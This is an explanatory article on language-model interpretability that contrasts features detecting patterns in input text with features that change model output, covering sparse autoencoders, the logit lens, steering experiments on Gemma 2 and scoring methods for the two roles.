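# Input features and output features in language models: telling what a feature detects from what it does

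## What a feature is, and how a model reads and writes it

A language model is a neural network that takes in some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Interpretability researchers study the computation in between, which consists of long lists of numbers. Most of these numbers mean little on their own, so researchers break the computation into features. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that researchers treat as a single variable. For example, one feature's value might be high when the text is about television shows and near zero otherwise.

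*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model has read, from output features, which mainly change what the model writes in a way a person can understand. A feature with a promising label may do only one of these jobs. It might detect requests for malware, and so be useful for warning someone when the model reads one, without being useful for changing what the model writes. Both roles depend on how the transformer works, which is the network design behind most current language models.

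### The path of one token

Much of the research on this question uses Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind. According to the technical report *Gemma 2* (2024), the model has 26 layers, an internal width of 2,304 numbers and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens (words, fragments of words and other short strings).

Suppose the text contains the word "primary". The model looks the token up in its embedding matrix, which holds one vector of 2,304 numbers for each vocabulary entry. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at this position. The residual stream is a running vector, one per token position, that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, and also called a feed-forward layer). If $h$ is the stream, $A$ the attention block and $M$ the MLP block, then one layer performs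 two additions, leaving aside some normalisation:

$$h' = h + A(h), \qquad h'' = h' + M(h')$$

Attention also carries information from the streams at earlier positions to the current one, so the vector at "primary" can come to reflect whether the sentence concerns schools or elections. The MLP block works on each position separately. "Reading" here means multiplying the stream by a matrix of weights, and "writing" means adding the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

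After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by a second matrix, the unembedding, which also has one vector per vocabulary token. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

Along this path, the vector must change from a code for the word just read into a prediction of the next word. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, where the embedding feeds directly into the unembedding. The best such a model can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". Despite its name, the unembedding does not reverse the embedding.

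Some models nevertheless use a single matrix for both purposes, which is called tied embeddings. All three sizes of Gemma 2 do this. In the 2B model, which has about 2.6 billion parameters, it avoids a second matrix of 590 million. Llama 3 and most other recent models with many billions of parameters keep two separate matrices. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in untied models, a token's embedding and unembedding vectors are largely orthogonal, meaning they point in unrelated directions.

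A tied matrix is a compromise between the input and output roles, and it is closer to the output one. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared one tied and one untied training run of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo. They fitted the best linear map between each pair of matrices, then measured how similar the vectors for the same token were. The tied matrix had an average similarity of 0.72 to the untied output matrix and 0.53 to the untied input matrix. The two runs used different versions of the training data, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia also found the tied matrix closer to the output matrix. Tying also makes directions ambiguous, which matters for Gemma 2 in particular. If a vector inside the model lies along the direction for "primary", it may be a trace of the word the model has just read or a push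 towards writing that word, and the direction alone does not show which.

### Keys and values in the MLP

The split between reading and writing is already present inside the MLP block. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the block as a sum over its neurons, here without the bias terms:

$$M(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ has two vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The key determines how strongly the neuron fires. The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ is large when the incoming vector $x$ points the same way as the key, and the function $f$, which in the simplest case replaces negative numbers with zero, turns this product into an activation. The neuron then adds $v_i$, which is the same for every text, to the stream, scaled by the activation. Newer models such as Gemma 2 compute the activation as a product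 of two terms, each computed from $x$, but the output is still a sum of value vectors scaled by their activations.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 passages that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for recurring patterns in these passages and found at least one for every sampled key. A key in layer 1 fired on text ending in "substitutes", while a key in layer 16 fired on passages about television shows. In general, the lower layers responded to surface patterns, often a shared last word, and the upper layers responded more to topics.

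To test the values, the team multiplied each value vector by the model's output matrix, which ranks the whole vocabulary by how much the vector raises each token's score. They then checked whether the top-ranked token was the next word in the passage that activated the key most. For one value in layer 15, the top token was "each", which was the next word in 68% of the key's top fifty passages. The match rate was close to zero in the first ten layers and rose to 3.5% in the upper ones, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Some upper-layer neurons therefore do link a pattern in the text to a likely continuation. For the great majority, though, the key was readable but the value's top token was not the next word. The team suggested that the lower layers may not code tokens the same way as the output matrix, which would make the ranking uninformative there.

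### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers often look past individual neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The most common alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of many. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 of them for Gemma 2, covering every layer of the 2B and 9B models. Given an activation vector $x$, the SAE computes

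$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It produces a list $a$ of feature activations, much longer than $x$ itself: the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs have about 16,400 features for the 2,304 numbers of Gemma 2 2B. The function $\sigma$ sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature. The second equation is the decoder, which assembles the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from whichever features remain active. Training minimises

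$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_0$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the active features, with $\lambda$ setting the price of each one.

Written out feature by feature, the SAE has the same shape as the MLP block:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i \sigma(e_i \cdot x + b_i)\, d_i$$

The encoder direction $e_i$ is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and acts as a key, which determines how strongly the feature activates. The decoder direction $d_i$ is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and acts as a value, the vector that an active feature contributes. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, observe that earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder direction alone. They define a feature as the pair of encoder and decoder directions, because either may be interpretable without the other. Lieberum and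 colleagues call the learned units "latents" to distinguish them from any concepts the model itself may represent, but most papers call both "features".

Although an SAE resembles an MLP, it is not part of the model. When an MLP neuron fires, its value vector enters the residual stream. Researchers fit an SAE to stored activations after the model is trained (4 billion tokens' worth for the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs), and the model runs the same without it. A feature "writes" its decoder direction only in the sense that the direction accounts for part of a vector that was already there, or that a researcher edits the vector along it. The training loss above also has no term for the model's output. It rewards a faithful and sparse description of $x$, and a direction can contribute to that whether or not later layers use it.

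The description is also incomplete. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested a Gemma Scope SAE fitted to the MLP output in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the SAE captured about 70% of the variance. On standard interpretability tests, the model's own neurons scored in much the same range as the SAE features. The paper also cites a finding that SAEs extract interpretable features even from transformers with random, untrained weights. A clear label is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the model computes with the feature.

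### Tools for assigning a role

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property they chose in advance, such as whether the text is in Spanish. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

The other tools concern a feature's effects on the output. Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero, which subtracts $a_i d_i$ from the activation vector at that layer, then runs the rest of the model to see what changes. Steering raises or fixes the activation, or adds the decoder direction, to move the output towards a concept while keeping the text coherent. In a demonstration for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a model answers a question with a disclaimer that it has no personal preferences, but when a set of "pirate" features is switched on, it says it is fond of plundering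 treasure. Attribution estimates how much a feature contributed to one output without running such an experiment, usually by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which a chosen logit changes as the activation changes.

The logit lens requires no intervention. In its original form, it applies the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applies it to the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower displayed layers give loose continuations such as "been" and "not". The words "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29, so the lens shows the answer forming across layers.

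Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the same operation to SAE features. With $U$ for the unembedding, the formula for the decoder direction of feature $i$ is

$$\ell_i = U\,\text{norm}(d_i)$$

The result is one score per vocabulary token, and the highest-scoring tokens summarize what the feature promotes. The method takes little compute because it needs only the weights and no text, but it leaves out what later layers do with the direction.

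### Two features of Gemma 2 2B

Arad and colleagues give an example in which this summary misleads. Feature 9508 in layer 8 has a clear logit lens list, whose top five tokens are all forms of "primary" with different capitalization and spacing. The list for feature 8827 in layer 22 is equally clear and consists of forms of "hair". From the lists alone, a researcher would have no reason to expect one feature to be better than the other at making the model write about its subject.

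The team steered with both features, starting from the words "She saw a". At a low setting, neither had a visible effect, and the model continued with a woman in the distance, dressed in black. As they turned up the hair feature, the model wrote fluently and on topic about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a still higher setting, it just repeated the word "hair". The "primary" feature never produced a usable sentence about anything primary. At a medium setting, the woman became a teacher, which the team counted as no effect. At a high setting, the model wrote "school" again and again, as if the previous word had been "primary".

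That last result fits with the feature firing mostly on the word "primary". Turning it up appears to have made the later layers respond as if the model had just read the word, so they predicted what usually comes next. By contrast, the tokens that most strongly activate the hair feature are not forms of "hair". The two features have equally tidy labels, but they relate to the words on those labels in different ways. We need a way to tell which relation holds for a given feature, preferably without steering with thousands of them one at a time.

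## Two sides of one feature: what activates it and what it changes

The "primary" and "hair" features suggest that features come in two kinds, some better for detection and others for control. That claim assumes that, for every feature, what activates it and what it changes are separate facts. A single feature could fire on mentions of hair and also make the model write about hair, but a researcher would still need separate evidence for each, because neither fact follows from the other.

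### The direction that detects and the direction that changes

Even in a simple linear system, the best direction for detecting a variable usually differs from the direction that changes it. Neuroscientists met this problem before interpretability researchers did. They train linear classifiers on recordings from many places in the brain, for example to tell whether a person is imagining moving their left hand or their right. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why the places with the largest weights may not be the ones involved in the task. In the worst case, a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue.

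Their simplest example needs only two measurements. Suppose an activation vector $x$ contains a signal $s$, which the researcher cares about, and a distractor $d$:

$$x = s\,(1,0) + d\,(1,1)$$

In a language model, $s$ might be how medical the text is and $d$ how formal it is. The first number in $x$ is then $s + d$, and the second is just $d$. To recover the signal, subtract the second number from the first, which amounts to reading along the direction $(1,-1)$:

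$$(1,-1)\cdot x = (s+d) - d = s$$

This works for any value of $d$. If $s = 3$ and $d = 10$, then $x = (13, 10)$ and the difference is 3.

Now suppose the researcher wants to increase $s$ and adds the same direction to $x$. The vector becomes $(14, 9)$, which corresponds to $s = 5$ and $d = 9$. The signal has risen by 2 and the distractor has fallen by 1, because

$$(1,-1) = 2\,(1,0) - 1\,(1,1)$$

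The representation has become more medical and also less formal. Reading along $(1,-1)$ again would show the rise in $s$ but not the change in $d$, so someone who checked the intervention with the original detector would think it had changed only $s$. The direction that changes $s$ alone is $(1,0)$, but it is a poor detector because reading along it gives $s + d$, which is 13 in this example and mostly distractor.

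Haufe and colleagues call the detecting direction a filter and the direction along which a variable appears in the data a pattern. A filter must respond to the signal and cancel everything else. The weight of $-1$ on the second number is there to cancel the distractor, and is not evidence that the signal is present in that number. A pattern doesn't depend on the distractor. If the distractor lay along $(1,2)$ instead of $(1,1)$, the filter for $s$ would have to change to $(1,-\tfrac{1}{2})$, but the pattern would still be $(1,0)$.

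With noisy data, the misleading weight can be the largest one. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in their average value on the first measurement, while the noise in the two measurements is correlated. The first measurement alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second only 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second measurement twice the weight of the first. The pattern, which here is the difference between the two class averages, is zero for the second measurement.

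A filter can be converted into a pattern if the covariance of the data is known. For a single variable with filter $w$ and recovered value $\hat s = w\cdot x$, the formula is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The numerator is the covariance between each measurement and the recovered value. In the two-number example, if $s$ and $d$ are uncorrelated and have variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$, then

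$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2+\sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2\\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing by $\sigma_s^2$ gives $(1,0)$, as it should. By the same formula, the filter and the pattern point in the same direction if the measurements are uncorrelated and equally variable. Haufe and colleagues add that measurements in real brain data are hardly ever uncorrelated.

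The conversion works only if the signal is uncorrelated with everything else in the data. Suppose medical text also tends to be formal, so that $s$ and $d$ have a covariance of $c$. The formula then returns $(1,0) + \tfrac{c}{\sigma_s^2}(1,1)$, which includes some of the distractor's direction because $d$ tends to vary with $s$ in the data. Adding this vector would change both variables. Such correlations are common in text, so the covariance of a model's activations is not enough to find a direction that changes only one concept.

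In a language model, a probe's weight vector and an SAE feature's encoder direction are both filters, and the feature's decoder direction is the corresponding pattern. Distractors are usual here because, as Liu and Deng note, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The decoder directions therefore cannot all be perpendicular, so an encoder direction has to respond to its own feature without responding to the many others that overlap with it.

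The comparison with brain recordings is limited because adding the right pattern sets the variable $s$ inside the model but may not change the text. Later layers might not use $s$, or might use it for something unexpected. A feature's effect therefore depends on both its decoder direction and the rest of the network.

### How far apart the two sides are in real models

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and $-1$ if they are opposite. The filter and pattern in the example above have a cosine of 0.71. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so even a moderate cosine between a reading and a writing direction is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

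Liu and Deng report high alignment between encoder and decoder directions in the SAEs for Gemma 2. This is unsurprising because an SAE has to reconstruct its input, so the encoder detects a direction and the decoder adds it back. The activation threshold probably helps too. If a neighbouring feature overlaps only slightly with the encoder direction, the threshold can keep the activation at zero, which reduces how far the encoder direction must tilt away from the neighbour.

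The causes and effects of these features may still differ. The cosine compares two vectors at the same point in the model. The text and the earlier layers determine when a direction appears at that point, and the later layers determine what effect it has. So even a feature with identical encoder and decoder directions could fire on one concept and promote another.

MLP neurons are a more direct test, since they are part of the model and what they write is a new contribution to the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the reading and writing weights of neurons in 12 models, including Gemma 2 2B. In these models each neuron has two reading vectors, a gate $w_{\text{gate}}$ and a linear input $w_{\text{in}}$, as well as one output vector $w_{\text{out}}$. Leaving out normalisation, it adds

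$$g(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

to the stream, where $g$ keeps large positive numbers roughly as they are and shrinks large negative ones to almost zero. The gate thus controls whether the neuron does much at all, and the linear input controls how much of the output vector it adds and with which sign.

Suppose all three vectors lie along the direction for the word "review". If $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ point the same way, the neuron detects a prediction of "review" and strengthens it, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. If they point in opposite ways, the neuron weakens the prediction it detects, which is depletion. The gate vector can also lie along a different direction, such as one for "the next word is a verb". The neuron then strengthens or weakens "review" only if the model is predicting a verb. The output vector may also be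 roughly perpendicular to both $w_{\text{in}}$ and the gate vector, in which case the neuron writes something different from what it detects.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction they read, counting a cosine of 0.5 or more in either sign as a match. The share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than four-fifths of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, whose output is aligned with the linear input but not with the gate. The other 75% of neurons fall below the cutoff, but their two sides can still be related. Their cosines do not cluster around zero, and many of them lean less strongly towards enrichment or depletion.

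In all 12 models, the median cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ changes from positive in the early-middle layers to negative in the last ones. The early-middle neurons may be adding related information, such as "Dublin" when the text mentions Ireland, while the late ones may be removing information that the next-word prediction does not need. This is a hypothesis that the researchers planned to test with ablations. Cosines close to 1 or $-1$ are very uncommon, so neurons rarely write back exactly what they read. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found cosines only between about $-0.8$ and $0.8$.

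Two neurons in OLMo 7B illustrate this. One in layer 28 promotes "review" when the residual stream already favors "review". Another in layer 29 promotes "these" when the stream favors "today" or "nowadays", apparently because "these days" would be a natural continuation. Gerstner and Schütze picked their examples from late-layer neurons with unusually clear output tokens, so they may not be typical.

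Angles are also an imperfect guide to meaning, because perpendicular vectors can concern the same concept. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with $(1,1)$. A neuron that uses them as its two reading vectors can check for the concept at $(1,1)$ in two different ways, which makes it more selective than a neuron that checks once. Gerstner and Schütze found several such neurons. Similar vectors can also concern different concepts, as with Ireland and Dublin. Researchers therefore have to run the model to learn whether a feature's inputs predict its effects.

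### What a label drawn from activating text predicts

Most feature labels are based on what activates the feature. Researchers run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages that activate a feature most, and have another language model write a short description of them. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL this way. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether these labels described the neurons' inputs, and then whether they described anything the model used, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023).

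The test on inputs used 300 neurons sampled from the 0.6% whose labels scored highest in OpenAI's own evaluation. It included sentences containing words that fit each label and sentences on which the neuron fired. The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their labels, and only half of the words that made them fire fit the label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

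OpenAI's score had missed these errors partly because it used only ten passages per neuron, five top-activating and five random. For example, if a neuron fires only on "2000", the label "the years 2000 and 2001" would probably still get a perfect score, because "2001" is unlikely to appear in five random passages.

Huang and colleagues tested neurons' effects with tasks in which the answer depends on the concept in the label. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher runs the model on this prompt but replaces a neuron's activation with the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. The actual tasks concerned numbers, verb tense and capital cities, and the team swapped groups of neurons, starting with those whose labels fit the concept best. On most tasks, these groups had about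 as much effect as random groups of the same size. Groups chosen by labels about numbers had more effect than random ones. The team found no task on which a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

This is clear evidence against the labels, but weaker evidence that what activates a neuron doesn't predict its effects. For comparison, the team also ranked neurons by how closely their measured activations tracked the relevant words, without using any label. The groups chosen this way had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons accounted for about 80% of the effect of swapping every neuron. So what activated these neurons did predict their influence, at least for groups of hundreds, and a good part of the labels' failure must come from describing the inputs badly.

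In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic studied 29 SAE-style features from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, all of which activated on text related to social bias or political views. It turned each feature up and down and measured the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, focusing on a range of steering strengths that left the model's general knowledge mostly intact.

Many of the effects matched the features' labels. Over that range, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and one for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. Other effects did not match. A feature that fired on discussions of gender bias was labeled "gender bias awareness", so a reader might have expected it to lower the model's gender bias score, but the score rose by 10% as the feature's activation increased. The age bias score also rose, by 13%. The anti-abortion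 feature did not appear to fire on text about immigration, yet it increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Anthropic described "a disconnect between feature activation context and resulting behavior".

The features' labels thus predicted some effects on their own subject, but not always the direction of those effects or which other subjects they would reach. The effects may have spread because adding a direction can change more than one variable, as in the two-number example. The model may also link certain political positions, however it is influenced. In a limited comparison, Anthropic found that prompting the model towards a position had off-target effects similar to those of steering. The steering also applied to the whole conversation, including the user's question, so some of the change may have come from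 how the model processed the question. Anthropic tested only 29 of the millions of features that the SAE had learned.

### Labels from the writing side

If the text that activates a feature is an unreliable guide to its effects, an obvious remedy is to label the feature from its effects instead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a large scale. Its opening example is a feature that fires mainly on text about business and finance, especially competition. When a researcher amplifies it, the model writes about war. Either description alone would be misleading, but they make sense together because the feature promotes "war" in settings where a phrase such as "trade war" or "bidding war" would fit.

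A blog post by the same team, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gives a second case, from layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. The feature's strongest inputs include "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", while the tokens most associated with its output are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". It seems to fire on events and promote the words that place them in time, as in "election year". It would therefore be the wrong feature to use for detecting mentions of time, or to amplify to get more text about elections.

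The team compared three ways of producing labels. In each case, the model GPT-4o mini turned the evidence into a description.

- MaxAct is the standard method and uses the passages that activate the feature most.
- VocabProj applies the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction and uses the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
- TokenChange fixes the feature at a high activation while the model processes 32 random snippets of text, then uses the tokens whose logits changed most on average. Unlike VocabProj, it includes what the later layers do.

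Each label then went through two tests. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's highest activation in each sentence is greater, on average, for the first five. If an SAE feature stays at zero on all ten sentences, its label fails, so poor labels can pass well below 50% of the time.

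In the output test, the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" with the feature fixed at several strengths. It then does the same with two other features picked at random, which gives three sets of text. A judge model receives the label and all three sets, and the label passes if the judge picks the set produced with the labeled feature. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The experiments covered 4,160 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, and 2,560 MLP neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the table of main results below, each cell gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. The margin of error is between one and three points. "Combined evidence" means that GPT-4o mini saw the material from all three methods at once, and "joined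 labels" means that the team put the three finished descriptions together.

| Source of the label | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream SAEs | Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
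| Combined evidence | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| Joined labels | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

The neurons in the last column show the largest gap. Labels from activating text passed the input test 85.6% of the time, so they described well what made the neurons fire, but they passed the output test only 36.9% of the time, barely above chance. For these neurons, the team also tried an improved form of MaxAct, which writes several candidate descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the activations. This raised the input score to 89.8% but the output score only to 39.0%. The GPT-2 XL study could not provide this evidence because its labels were too inaccurate to show whether a correct account of the inputs would have predicted the effects.

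For the residual stream features of Gemma 2, the gap was smaller but in the same direction. MaxAct was 6.5 points ahead of VocabProj on inputs and 7.3 points behind it on outputs. But the pattern fails for the SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B. Gur-Arieh and colleagues state as a general result that the output-based methods score higher on the output test, but here MaxAct scored 71.8%, level with TokenChange and well ahead of VocabProj. Activating text was a good guide to the effects of those features, at least for picking one text out of three. How well a feature's inputs predict its effects evidently varies with the model and the kind of feature.

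Using evidence from both sides generally worked best. For Gemma 2, the best combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. Output evidence improved even the input score, which suggests that the tokens a feature promotes often help clarify an ambiguous set of activating passages. For the neurons, however, VocabProj alone scored slightly higher on outputs than any combination. Some of the gain from joining labels may also come from the format, because a label that mentions several concepts gives the judge more chances to find a match.

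The team compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 features, using only descriptions that had passed the tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For another 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, such as events and units of time. For a further 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. For example, one feature fired on mentions of notable places and organisations, while its output tokens suggested self-reflection and purpose. In this sample, a single label could therefore describe both sides of fewer than half the features.

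An experiment on "dead" features also suggests a link between the two sides. Dead features never activate on the text researchers have used to study them, so MaxAct has no examples to use. They made up as much as 29% of some Gemma 2 SAEs. The experiment used the output tokens of 1,850 dead features to build prompts that might activate them. At least one prompt worked for 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only for 9% of those in the MLP outputs. In most successful cases, a prompt with just one of these tokens after the start-of-text marker was enough.

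For many residual stream features, a word associated with the feature's output also activates it. This may be partly due to Gemma 2's design. With tied embeddings and closely aligned encoder and decoder directions, a feature whose decoder direction favours a token is likely to respond when that token enters the model. The team also tried up to 1,600 prompts per feature, so some of the activations may be due to chance.

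The output test also has limits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it fairly noisy, and they did not separate concepts that a feature promotes from those it suppresses. A label also needs only to fit one text better than two others, which is a much weaker requirement than reliable control. Most importantly, a label can fail either because it describes the wrong effect or because the feature has no recognisable effect. Even the best labels failed for a third of Gemma 2's residual stream features and half of its MLP features. The team suggests that MLP features may be harder to steer with because each MLP layer changes the stream only gradually. The "primary" feature, which had no usable effect at any setting, would probably fail under any description.

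## Input features and output features as two kinds

Arad and colleagues offer an explanation for features like "primary", which seem to have no effect that any label could describe. They argue that most features are either input features or output features, and propose a score for each role. In Gemma 2, features with a high input score rarely have a high output score, and the two kinds occur at different depths.

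This result is clear as a description of the scores, but less clear as evidence for two kinds of feature. Both scores depend on the same list of tokens, and depth alone could produce the pattern.

### Forerunners

Researchers had already found a similar division among neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds and looked for neurons that fire on the same text in every model. Only 1 to 5% of neurons did. The most common type of these neurons fires when the current token is a particular word or word fragment, and is found mostly in the first two layers.

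The team then set the inputs aside and multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding, which gives its direct effect on every token in the vocabulary. The shape of this distribution distinguishes several sorts of neuron:

- A prediction neuron raises the scores of a small, coherent set of tokens and leaves most others alone. One example promotes whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Its distribution has a long positive tail.
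- A suppression neuron has a long negative tail. One example lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- A partition neuron shifts most of the vocabulary, for instance by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest.

Prediction neurons become common after about the middle of the model, and suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, which could have produced this pattern, so the team repeated the analysis on five Pythia models and found largely the same results.

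Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, placed these neurons in a broader account of what happens at each depth. When they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, the models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy, except that removing the first layer was catastrophic. Based on this and other evidence, they proposed four stages of inference. The model first joins tokens into words and names, then builds features from the context. In its second half it turns those features into next-token predictions, and the last layers sharpen the predictions by removing what is no longer needed. Prediction neurons peak at about 85% of the model's depth. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that more than one stage can happen at once.

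Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar order among features from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. It reports that features that fire on specific tokens are common in early layers, features that promote specific tokens are common in late layers, and more abstract features lie between them. The paper labels the token-promoting features "say X", where X is the promoted token.

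*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin" features. When the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Both Anthropic papers base the early-to-late order on the prompts they examined, and neither counts the features in each role.

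### The two scores

Arad and colleagues wanted measures that would apply to any SAE feature. Both their scores start from the feature's logit lens list $\ell$, the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most.

For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 passages that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each passage where the activation is highest. If $T$ is the collection of these tokens, the score is the fraction that also appear on the list:

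$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The "primary" feature scores 0.822. Nearly all the published input scores are multiples of 1/45, which suggests the team typically had 45 passages per feature. If so, the "primary" feature fired hardest on a listed token in 37 of 45 passages. The "hair" feature scores 0, so none of the tokens on which it fired hardest were on its list of words for hair.

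For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researchers push the feature's activation up by ten times the strongest feature activation on that prompt. They then find the token from the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions. Let $r$ be its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The score is the change in a rank-weighted probability:

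$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

When the output score is large enough to be of interest, it is essentially the probability of the most likely token on the list. The prompt is neutral, so the original value is usually close to zero. The rank also hardly matters, because a token of rank $r$ cannot have a probability above $1/r$. A token with a probability of at least 0.01 must therefore be in the top 100, and with Gemma 2's 256,128 tokens its rank factor is at least 0.9996.

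The "hair" feature scores 0.808, meaning that after the push, the model gives one of the listed tokens a probability of about 81% as the next word after "In my experience,". The "primary" feature scores 0.000005, close to the 0.000004 probability of a token picked at random from the vocabulary. Even after a very large push, the most likely word on its list had almost no chance of appearing.

### How the scores vary with depth

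The team computed both scores for 100 randomly chosen features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200 features. In the first half of each model, input scores tend to be high and output scores are close to zero. In the last third, the reverse holds. Some layers in between have low scores on both measures. Most features scored high on one measure and close to zero on the other.

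For many features in Gemma 2, the logit lens evidently gives meaningful lists even in early layers, where one might worry that its lists are often meaningless. For example, one feature in layer 1 fires on "cleared" and "clearing", and its list includes "clearance" and "cleaned". Its input score is 0.844, which would be very unlikely if the list were noise.

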